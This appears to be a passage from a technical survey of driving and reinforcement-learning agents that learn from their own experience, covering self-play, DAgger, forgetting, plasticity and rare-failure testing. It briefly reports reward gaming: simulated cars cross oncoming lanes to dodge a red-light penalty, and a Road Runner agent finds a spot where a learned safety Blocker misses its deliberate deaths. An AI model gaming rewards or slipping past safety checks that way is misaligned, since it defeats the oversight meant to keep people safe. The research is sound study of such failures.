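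Another comparison, using the single-path network, helps to separate the effect of the student's own practice from the effect of changing traffic. Behaviour cloning in Gigapixel led to a HUGSIM score of 18.6, DAgger with one practising car among replayed traffic led to 30.1, and self-play DAgger led to 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came with the student's own practice. The remaining gain of about three points can't all be attributed to changing traffic, because in self-play every car also supplies training examples.

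Rowe and colleagues evaluated the student's driving but not how its pictures changed during training. Since the student steered every car, better driving must have changed the views that Gigapixel drew, but we can again only infer by how much. Gigapixel would be a good place to measure this change because the simulator has the exact position of everything it draws.

### What copies of the learner do not teach

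In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried an approach similar to GIGAFLOW's on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two networks were about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's size, and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving. On the main test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the networks scored about 30 out of 100, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The researchers then studied the failures, mostly those of the network trained on 57 years.

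Some of the red-light violations came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane and penalised cars for crossing it, so some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA uses a stricter rule for cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes.

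The cars also developed their own rules for giving way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line telling it to yield. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, the result changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but not to follow the yield rule that human drivers would expect.

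Self-play can't easily correct such habits because they work when the other cars are copies of the same policy. In the Atari experiments, the passive agent kept its errors because its data rarely included their consequences. A self-play car that relies on others to give way may keep that habit for a similar reason, since the others usually do give way. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies relied too heavily on cooperation. For example, when the policy met an oncoming car while overtaking in CARLA, both cars sometimes stopped and neither made room.

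A car's safety in training also depends on the other cars. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 would appear in only 19% of random pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions. The other car's penalty made little difference. A careful car's data therefore include crashes that it might not prevent by driving better, and these become rarer only if the other cars drive better.

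### Half an hour of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) argues that one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads is that they behave differently from human drivers. It proposes rewarding cars for driving as a large model of human drivers would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human driving data would be enough.

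Researchers first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on a small set of human recordings, then froze it. A new policy learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training also penalised the new policy when its action probabilities differed from the clone's, measured by KL divergence in the states the new policy reached. The new policy still produced its own training data, although the human recordings stayed fixed.

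The researchers tested the policies among replayed human traffic. A drive counts as clean if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions caused by the policy | Drives that left the road | Clean drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
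| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The share of clean drives did not noticeably increase, because the cars left the road more often. The remaining collisions were milder in the researchers' severity analysis, where the share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Policies trained with human data also took longer to finish an episode, averaging 64 steps (6.4 seconds) compared with 38 steps (3.8 seconds) for policies trained without such data. Discounting favours early arrival, but human drivers usually take longer. So two policies that both reach their goals safely in about 97% of drives can produce quite different data.

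Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also trained policies among replayed human traffic, which never reacts or improves. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of drives in that traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of themselves drove the other cars. The self-play policies with at least 30 minutes of human data collided less often among copies of themselves, at a rate of at most 0.2%, than in replayed traffic. The researchers see this as a sign that changing, reactive traffic makes a policy more robust. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that each policy drives best in the kind of traffic it trained with.

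Engineers can also add traffic that doesn't improve with the learner. Wu and colleagues criticise GIGAFLOW for relying on random variation to produce rare situations. TerraZero adds scripted road users and obstacles to self-play, including construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The scripted road users don't become more considerate as the policy improves. The resulting policy, trained without human demonstrations, was the first fully learned one to lead both a standard planning benchmark and InterPlan, which tests rare and difficult encounters. Training also used real maps from several cities and varied how the vehicles handled, so the result can't be credited to the scripted additions alone.

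## Driving systems: recorded driving against practice

A driver trained on recordings meets unfamiliar situations as soon as it makes its own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues measured how unfamiliar these situations are for SimLingo, a camera-based network that learned by imitating an expert program in the CARLA simulator. They used the *time to collision*, which is how long the car would take to hit another road user if both kept their current course and speed. A car 15 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

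On the Bench2Drive benchmark's short CARLA routes, SimLingo's times to collision were far shorter than those in its training data, because the expert program that generated the data rarely comes close to a crash. Zhong and colleagues analysed 68 of SimLingo's failed routes and found collisions in 53 (78%), nearly always with another vehicle.

The training data and the test drives came from different routes, which may account for part of the difference. But the expert program succeeds on 92% of the benchmark's routes and SimLingo on only 67%, so a good driver can avoid most of SimLingo's failures.

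### Training on the seconds before a crash

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, RoG-DAgger, is a version of DAgger in which SimLingo drives in the simulator and an expert program takes over when things go wrong. The standard expert for this job often recommends plans that would still lead to a crash, including 43% of its plans in the last second before a collision.

The standard expert mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned path. The new one also tries moving the path sideways by up to 3 metres and driving through junctions at reduced speed. It takes over near the estimated *point of no return*, the last moment when the program can still find a plan that avoids the crash. An earlier takeover would keep SimLingo out of the situations it needs to learn about. The new expert also ignores road users outside SimLingo's camera view, since SimLingo can't learn to react to something it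 doesn't see.

The researchers collected about 51,000 examples, many of them from the two seconds before an accident, and mixed them with the original training data. In the table, the success rate is the share of routes driven successfully. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Test | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
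| Bench2Drive, success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2 (routes about ten times longer), driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenarios, success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, altered scenarios, success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

These gains depended on better labels and better timing. Ordinary DAgger also uses SimLingo's own mistakes, but with the standard expert and the usual takeover rules it reached a success rate of 66.7% on Bench2Drive, no better than before. Removing any one of the three changes to the expert lowered the success rate to between 68.9% and 69.9%. The standard expert drives better than the new one, with a success rate of 92% against 82%, so a program's own driving is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

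### Lower error on recordings, worse driving

Engineers often test a driving network in open loop. They show it recorded scenes and measure its *displacement error*, the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. This test is easy to run, but the network's plans don't affect the scenes it sees next.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They first trained it further on recordings of human driving, then on states it reached while driving in the simulator AlpaSim. AlpaSim reconstructs real streets from recordings and draws what the camera would see from the car's new position. A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road or its route, and up to 1 otherwise. The average score over 433 test scenes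 rose from 0.38 to 0.77 after training on recordings, and to 0.91 after training on the system's own driving.

In a side test, the researchers trained one version longer on recordings. It had the lowest displacement error in its family, but 18 more scenes ended with the car causing a collision or leaving the road, the largest increase among their variants. The average score did not change measurably. Most of the side tests were single training runs, so the exact number means little.

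Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *OPTED*. They trained two camera-based networks, TransFuser and VaVAM, in three ways and tested them in the AlpaSim simulator. The first method continued to clone human recordings. The second let the network drive but kept its training close to the recorded human path. The third, OPTED itself, let the network drive freely, while a teacher trained by reinforcement learning supplied the path it should have taken from each state. Errors cover the first three seconds of the planned path.

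| Training | TransFuser: error | TransFuser: driving score | VaVAM: error | VaVAM: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4.34 m | 26.5 | 6.78 m | 3.9 |
| More cloning | 0.60 m | 12.8 | 4.43 m | 25.2 |
| Own driving, close to the human path | 0.75 m | 32.9 | 4.92 m | 30.7 |
| Own driving, with the teacher (OPTED) | 1.67 m | 41.8 | 6.20 m | 37.1 |

More cloning cut TransFuser's error by 86% but also halved its driving score. For VaVAM, cloning improved both numbers, so error is an unreliable guide to how well a network drives. The driving score can miss problems too. OPTED raised TransFuser's score and almost doubled the distance it drove between infractions, but the share of scenes with a collision that the car caused rose from 10.2% to 23.4%.

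The gap appears even in ordinary turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving networks on 269 turns from three simulators. Four of the networks planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, which starts each test from or near a recorded human position. When the same four had to drive the turns, they passed 9% to 68%, even under a more lenient rule.

Small errors of heading explain some of these failures. When the car entered a junction rotated 4 degrees towards the network's weak side, it failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Human drivers seldom enter a junction at the wrong angle, so a test that uses only positions from human driving will rarely reveal this weakness.

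### One small network, four training methods

The networks in these comparisons differ in design as well as training. To separate the two, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (*DriveMLP*, 2026) trained the same network of about 2.3 million parameters by four methods. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from human driving in four cities.

Their own method uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from the recordings. At each step, the car earns more if it is close to where the human driver was at that moment and travels at a similar speed:

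r = 0.7 · exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 · exp(−v / 4)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human driver's position, κ is how far the human driver moved since the previous step, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. If the human driver moved 3 metres and the car is 3 metres from the human's position but matches the human's speed, the reward is about 0.80. The episode ends with a penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the human drive. Other road users replay their recorded movements during training, so the human path remains a sensible target.

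The other methods were behaviour cloning, AIRL and BC-RL. AIRL learns a reward by training a second network to tell the learner's driving from the human's. BC-RL alternates cloning with reinforcement learning. Scores run from 0 to 100. In reactive traffic, the other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance.

| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
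| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| BC-RL | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying near the human drive | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The gap of 54 points in reactive traffic between the first and last methods hardly changed when the researchers made the network larger or smaller. But practice doesn't explain all of it. AIRL also learned from its own driving, and it did slightly worse than cloning in replayed traffic. When Canevaro and colleagues replaced their reward with simply the distance from the human driver, the score in reactive traffic fell to 47.6, and most of the benefit of practice disappeared.

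The cloned network was also a weak baseline. Flow Planner, a larger imitation network trained on recordings, scored 90.4 in replayed traffic and 83.3 in reactive traffic, so a better imitator can recover most of the difference. Receiving the car's current speed and steering as input may have handicapped the small cloned network. Canevaro and colleagues found that this information helped a network that practises and hurt one that clones. A cloned network can learn to continue whatever the car is already doing, which usually matches the recordings, without learning why the human driver did it.

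Practice helped most clearly when the car did not carry out the network's commands exactly. With strong random noise on the controls, the practised network still scored above 82 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, an imitation network that had scored 82.8 without noise, fell to nearly 40. Half of its training examples included artificial displacements from the human path, but these fixed displacements evidently did not replace the experience of meeting and correcting errors while driving.

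### Practice with different lessons

A learner's gains from its own driving also depend on how much it can learn from each drive. In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) took three driving networks that had learned by imitation and trained them further in CARLA. All the methods let the network drive and used the same basic reward for progress and penalties for infractions.

PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from what happened on each drive. Collisions are rare, so most moments contain little information about how to avoid one. GRPO, the method from the language-model experiments, here uses a short simulation to compare several possible paths from each state the network reaches. The network can then learn from every state, but the simulation may mispredict how other drivers react. CRAFT makes the same comparisons and corrects them with the collisions and violations that occur when the network actually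 drives. It also penalises large departures from a slowly updated copy of the network.

The table shows success rates on Bench2Drive.

| Method | HiP-AD | MindDrive | SparseDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 53.6% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 55.0% | 41.4% | 46.4% |
| PPO | 53.2% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| CRAFT | 56.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% |

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so CRAFT's gain for HiP-AD is six routes and PPO's loss is one. In a separate test with SparseDriveV2, the success rate was 46.4% with only the penalty for large departures, 48.2% with the comparisons added, and 50.5% with the corrections from real drives added as well. Since all these methods used the network's own driving, the differences between them come from the learning signal. The improvement over the original networks is weaker evidence for practice, because Chen, Ye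 and colleagues did not test a network given the same amount of further training on recordings.

### Dangerous scenes made to order

If recordings lack dangerous situations, engineers could create some instead of waiting for the learner to get into them. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) did this with 53 ordinary recorded street scenes. The program picks a point on the human driver's path and sends another car there so that the two would collide. It then searches for a safe response, either swerving or braking, and renders the matching camera images. In some scenes, the other vehicle is a stationary obstacle.

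The human recording determines where and when the conflict happens, and a search program determines the escape, so the learner's driving doesn't affect these scenes. The researchers trained two networks on 100 such scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, then tested them in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car on course for a collision and lets it respond.

After training on the constructed scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2% in 2,000 NeuroNCAP test drives, with improvements against oncoming, stationary and crossing vehicles. Before this training, the researchers had given SparseDrive nine extra manoeuvres to choose from, taken from the same scenes. These alone raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. NeuroNCAP draws its images with different software from the training scenes, so SparseDrive is unlikely to have just learned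 the quirks of one renderer.

The second network, UniAD, barely improved: its collision rate fell from 66.7% before training to 65.2% after. But on constructed scenes held back from training, its displacement error at three seconds fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99, while SparseDrive's rose from 1.97 metres to 2.39. If the researchers had judged by displacement error alone, they would have picked the wrong network as the success.

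SparseDrive's result shows that collisions can be greatly reduced without training on states that the learner produced. The researchers did not compare constructed scenes with practice, so the result does not show that constructed scenes are as good. The learner's driving still had some influence, because the researchers chose the version that drove best, which came after the second of five passes through the data. The test hazards also resembled the training hazards, since both involved vehicles on a collision course.

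Constructed data work less well when designers misjudge which situations are missing. Gao, Gao and colleagues traced failed turns to small heading errors, so they pushed openpilot off its line at junctions and taught it the way back. Afterwards it handled 23 of 27 turns with such a push, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But it did not pass more ordinary turns on any of the three benchmarks, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer. The pushes differed from the errors the network made on its own, and it had learned to correct them by relying more on the navigation route, which can lie metres from the correct lane.

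Designers can specify a collision course and calculate the right response, as with ALVINN's shifted images. The chain of small errors that takes a particular network off the road in a particular bend is harder to construct, because it depends on the network.

### What the learner's own states contribute

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) comes closest to changing only the source of the training states. It compares two versions of a network that predicts several possible paths for a vehicle and repeatedly updates them. In the first, each kind of prediction learns from positions that its own earlier predictions led to. In the second, it may have to continue from a position that a different prediction led to. With updates every half second, the second version left the road more often, its error in the final position was 59% higher, and its collision rate was 14% higher. With updates every two seconds,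 it still left the road more often (1.42% of the time compared with 0.86%) but collided less (1.92% compared with 2.38%). Training each kind of prediction on its own positions made the network more accurate, but not safer by every measure.

In the openpilot study, Gao, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the final training or of the software that controls the car, and measured how the average score changed. The full system averaged 0.91.

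| Removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| States from the system's own driving, with corrected paths | −0.117 |
| Human recordings with an artificially shifted car | −0.063 |
| Rule that limits speed behind another vehicle | −0.150 |

The system's own states and the artificial ones each helped, even when the other was included. Removing a hand-written rule caused the largest loss, raising the number of scenes in which the car caused a front collision from 15 to 76. None of the training changes had much effect on these collisions, because the corrected paths trained the system to steer but not to brake.

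Training on states from the system's own driving helped little without a corrected path or a penalty to learn from. In an earlier version that had no corrected paths, the researchers added these states and penalised plans that came too close to vehicles or the road edge. This raised the score by 0.111, but most of the gain disappeared when they kept the states and dropped the penalty.

The openpilot results on turns suggest the same for steering. Gao, Gao and colleagues, who studied the same trained system, found that leaving the labelled states from its own driving out of training lowered the share of turns it passed by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The system had trained in only one of the three simulators, so the benefit extended to simulators where it had not practised. However, the two studies share several authors and a base network, so they count as one line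 of evidence.

A network can learn the wrong behaviour in a simulator even when its own actions produce the states it trains on. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, built from real driving data. One takes a recorded image and shifts it to the car's new viewpoint. The further the car strays from the recorded path, the more visible flaws the image contains. A network can learn to use these flaws to estimate its distance from the path and steer back without using the view of the road, a shortcut that doesn't exist in a real car. The simulator also can't show how a neighbouring driver would react to a swerve. To limit the flaws, the engineers typically keep the car within 4 metres of its recorded position.

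The second simulator is a world model that generates each new camera image from earlier ones and the car's movement. It also receives images from a later point in the human recording, so it can produce a path from the learner's mistake back to normal driving. Networks trained in either simulator learned to keep their lane and change lanes, and comma.ai has used such networks in its driver-assistance system on real roads.

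## What the change costs: forgetting, lost flexibility and rare failures

A car that has learned to stay out of ditches collects little data about them. Its designers wanted that, but training usually continues, and the network then updates on data that rarely includes ditches. The good driver in the three-state example is in the ditch for one frame in 10,101. If training draws batches of 32 frames at random from its driving, only about one batch in 300 contains a ditch.

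### How a network forgets a danger it avoids

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned from old data while it trains on new data. Training on data from the open road can disturb the network's estimates for the ditch, since both depend on the same weights.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how a deep Q-network (DQN) can repeatedly learn to avoid a disaster and then forget. Once the network learns that an action leads to disaster, the learner stops taking it, and new experience gradually pushes the old disasters out of the replay buffer. After that, nothing in the training data keeps the action's estimated value low, and it can drift upwards until the learner tries the action again.

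A larger penalty for disasters doesn't help, because the network can forget a large penalty too. Keeping all past experience isn't enough either, because if the learner samples evenly from it, disasters still become a shrinking share of the training data.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, which increases uphill. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends. A good policy moves the player to the right until some point near the top, and to the left beyond it.

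The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with more training it ended up moving right everywhere, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. On the safe part of the hill, being further right is always better, and a network that has forgotten the edge can extend this pattern beyond it. Lipton and colleagues point out that a similar problem could occur in a vehicle rewarded for speed.

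The same weakness appeared in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the learner moves a cart to balance a pole. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN's failures settled at a constant rate instead of stopping.

### A permanent store of dangerous moments

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network called the *fear model*. It estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. Training works as follows:

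1. The learner acts and records each step in its replay buffer as usual.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that episode into a safe store. The danger store keeps its contents as the policy changes.
3. After each step, the program trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger store, with the label 1, and half from the safe store, with the label 0.
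4. The program also trains the DQN, but first subtracts the fear model's output from the target.

The new target for the value of an action is

r + γ · (highest value available in s′) − λ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, F(s′) is the fear model's estimate for it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Dangerous states make up half of the fear model's training data even if the learner hasn't visited one for a million steps, so its estimates no longer depend on which states the current policy visits.

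In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps, all the learners with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some learners with the same radius still failed often, because the warning came too late to keep the pole from falling. With a radius of 20 steps, learners with a fear model did far better than ordinary DQNs.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. They conclude that the learner needs to be warned about the states that come before a disaster, as well as reminded of the disaster itself.

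The results on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less clear. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the number of lost lives about the same. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, but the learner with a fear model did. The evidence that intrinsic fear prevents catastrophes, rather than speeding up learning, is therefore strongest in the toy tasks.

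The penalty can also make a policy too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and the same ε, the limit rises to 0.4, which gives little assurance for tasks such as overtaking a cyclist, where good behaviour sometimes passes close to danger.

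### A Pong player that kept relearning the same lesson

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured forgetting in a different kind of learner, which adjusts its action probabilities by policy gradient. The learner played Pong, moving a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the researchers declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone. For about four hours, a person watched the game and blocked every move that would have taken the paddle there, and the program penalised the learner for each attempt. Then a network called the *Blocker*, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over the blocking.

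With this protection, the learner mastered Pong without a catastrophe, but it kept attempting catastrophic moves. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, random moves, or both. The table shows the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the learner chose its moves | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
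| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice explains only a small part of the attempts at catastrophic moves. When the learner always took its most probable move, it attempted catastrophic moves only while it was still learning, so the updates must have brought those moves back. In a learner that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

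Other learners received the penalty without the Blocker's protection. Saunders and colleagues made the penalty in Pong larger than anything a learner could gain in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learners avoided most catastrophes but continued to cause some.

The Blocker stops a dangerous move whether or not the learner remembers the danger, so forgetting becomes harmless. But the Blocker is a supervised model, and the learner's progress changes its inputs. In the game Road Runner, the learner could score more by dying at a particular moment, because it could then repeat an easy level. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. The learner then found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen, which looked different from the rest of the game and presumably caused the Blocker to miss the danger.

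The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for a learner without a Blocker, but some deaths still occurred. The fear model handles new kinds of danger better because it stores examples from each disaster, but it gets those examples only after the disaster has happened.

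### Early data can do lasting harm

Despite catastrophic forgetting, old data can have a lasting harmful effect on a network, as Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To study this effect without a learner that chooses its own data, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the training data during the first 1,000 passes, then trained every network for another 1,500 passes on the complete, correct data.

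| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn anew on each pass and gradually phased out | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the photographs, with more added gradually | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the damage showed only on new photographs. More training on the correct data did not repair it.

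The training setup in the last row, which shows the most harm, is the closest to that of a car that first sees only the places near its starting point and later the rest of the road network. The match is loose because the early photographs stayed in the training set to the end, whereas a car's early crashes largely disappear from its data. The networks also went over a few photographs many times, which encourages memorising.

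Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to *legacy features*. A feature is an aspect of the input that the network has learned to respond to. A network trained on only a few photographs might learn to recognise ships by their blue background. When more photographs are added, this feature still works for many of them, so training tends to build on it instead of replacing it with a better one.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained networks on altered data and then on the correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by retraining only the last layer on the correct data. When those features were nearly useless, giving about 30% accuracy, the finished network was hardly worse than normal. Features that gave about 60% accuracy did much more harm, because they were useful enough that later training kept them. The networks with the worst early features recovered well,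 which also makes it unlikely that the networks had simply lost the ability to change.

Starting again with a new network would remove the legacy features, but the new network would have a beginner's policy and would have to gather its data all over again. Igl and colleagues' method, *iterated relearning* (ITER), avoids this. From time to time, a new network with random weights learns to reproduce the current network's outputs on current data. It then replaces the current network, and reinforcement learning continues. This works because the old network's outputs on its training data are still good, even if its features are not. In the CIFAR-10 test, new networks that learned only from the damaged networks' outputs reached the same test accuracy as networks trained normally.

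ITER improved PPO's results on several games from ProcGen, a benchmark that tests a policy on levels it has not practised. In the game Climber, the score rose on new levels but not on the training levels, as expected if the network had learned better features. These results are only indirect evidence that the learner's changing data had caused the problem because, as Igl and colleagues note, copying a network into a new one can improve accuracy even when the data never change.

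### Networks that lose the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment had a different problem, because they could still fit new data almost perfectly, which a network that has lost plasticity struggles to do. Researchers look for two signs of lost plasticity, a growing number of *dormant neurons* (units that hardly respond to any input) and a fall in the number of independent features. The passive Atari networks also showed this fall.

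Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, treat the problem as one of following a moving target. The last layer of a value network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. As the policy improves, the correct weights change, and training has to keep up. Training corrects a weight faster if its feature varies a lot between inputs. For uncorrelated features and a target that moves steadily, their equations imply

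lag = speed of the correct weight / (2 × variance of the feature)

Suppose two features have variances that add up to 2, and both correct weights move at speed 1. If each feature has a variance of 1, both learned weights lag behind the correct ones by 0.5. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the lags are about 0.26 and 5. The uneven split therefore reduces the lag for the stronger feature by about 0.24 but makes the lag for the weaker one ten times as large.

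Saheb Pasand and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pushes the features towards being *isotropic*, meaning they vary equally in every direction. The penalty also favours a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because extreme values are rare in that distribution. To save computation, the program checks the features along only a few random directions at a time.

The first test of the method used CIFAR-10 with labels reshuffled at intervals. An ordinary network recovered poorly after each shuffle, and more of its neurons became dormant. With the penalty, the network recovered faster and kept more of its neurons active.

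Saheb Pasand and colleagues tested the penalty on Atari by adding it to PQN, a recent method that learns action values. The area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score, improved in 51 of 57 games. The median improvement was 138%, which is a better guide to a typical game than the mean of 889%. The penalty also improved PPO in most games, but by less. The researchers suggest that PQN benefits more because it relies on bootstrapped targets, which move as the network learns.

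Other remedies for loss of plasticity include resetting part of the network, changing its architecture, adding training tasks, and using a different rule for updating the weights. On ten Atari games, the isotropic penalty gave a larger average improvement than four other ways of keeping features varied or well scaled. One of those four makes features isotropic without making them Gaussian.

One of the strongest alternatives is an update rule that estimates how sharply the error curves in different directions. It needs more memory and computation. Saheb Pasand and colleagues found that it also makes features more isotropic, and that their penalty closed much of the gap between ordinary PQN and PQN with this rule. With PPO, the rule did not reliably help and sometimes made results worse.

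No single remedy has settled the problem. The theory behind the isotropic penalty assumes that the spread of the features stays constant while the targets move. Saheb Pasand and colleagues also warn that equal spread may not suit tasks that need highly structured features.

### When failures become rare

The Twizy that learned to follow a lane got its most useful information when the safety driver took over. Kendall and colleagues foresaw that these interventions would become much rarer as a car improved, which would weaken the training signal. Even a network that forgot nothing and could still learn would then have little to learn from.

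Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, call the problem of rare failures the "curse of rarity". They put the average US driver's crash rate at 1.9 per million miles, or one crash in about 530,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour and ten decisions a second, a car would make more than 600 million decisions between crashes. Safety drivers take over more often than cars crash, but in California's 2021 figures the best self-driving cars still went about 50,000 miles between takeovers.

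Rare failures also make human supervision more time-consuming. In the Pong experiment, the learner initially attempted a catastrophic move about once in every 166 observations. The human supervisor needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting 120 examples of these moves took a little over four hours. After 200,000 frames of training, the rate had fallen to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

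Examples of danger are therefore easiest to collect while the learner is still bad. This works if beginners and experts face the same dangers, as they do in Pong. But a self-driving car's early slides into the ditch reveal little about the unusual traffic conflicts it might fail to handle years later.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues dealt with the rarity of failures by training the traffic around a self-driving car to create dangerous situations. In one simulated task, a policy controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points if the self-driving car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost none of the data helped it learn how to cause a crash.

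*Dense reinforcement learning* discards the steps at which a crash is not realistically possible within a short time, such as the next second. It then joins the remaining, critical steps so that the reward for a crash passes directly from one to the one before it. This removed 99.3% of steps and 80.5% of entire episodes. Trained with the same algorithm on only the critical steps, the policy learned to cause crashes.

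In the full testing method, the other vehicles behave like ordinary drivers except at selected moments, when they perform a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. If they drove dangerously all the time, the test would show how to make a car crash but not how often it crashes in normal use. To estimate that rate, the program weights each crash to correct for the extra danger. For example, if a swerve occurs in one of 10,000 ordinary encounters but in half of the test encounters, a crash that follows it counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash.

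In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives among ordinary traffic and about once in 310 among the trained traffic. After weighting, both methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to a chosen precision took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also tested a real car on two test tracks, with its software reacting to simulated vehicles as if they were on the road.

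Feng and colleagues trained a traffic policy to test how often a car crashes. They first let the policy generate its own training data. Crashes became more frequent as it learned, but the test underestimated the car's true crash rate. The estimate was correct when a fixed policy collected the data throughout training.

Michigan Engineering (2023) presents the method mainly as a way to make testing cheaper. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses it generates could also help train self-driving cars, but they leave this for later work.

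### Finding the cause of a takeover

Human takeovers of self-driving cars are another concentrated source of information, because each one suggests that something may have gone wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, list several reasons why training directly on these moments often fails. The car's mistake may have come before the takeover. A particular problem may have been recorded only once. Drivers also sometimes take over for reasons unrelated to the policy.

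Their method looks for the first moment when another road user did something unusual. A prediction model, trained on the policy's own past experience, generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the real position had a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, the method treats that moment as the start of the problem. If it finds no such moment, it discards the takeover.

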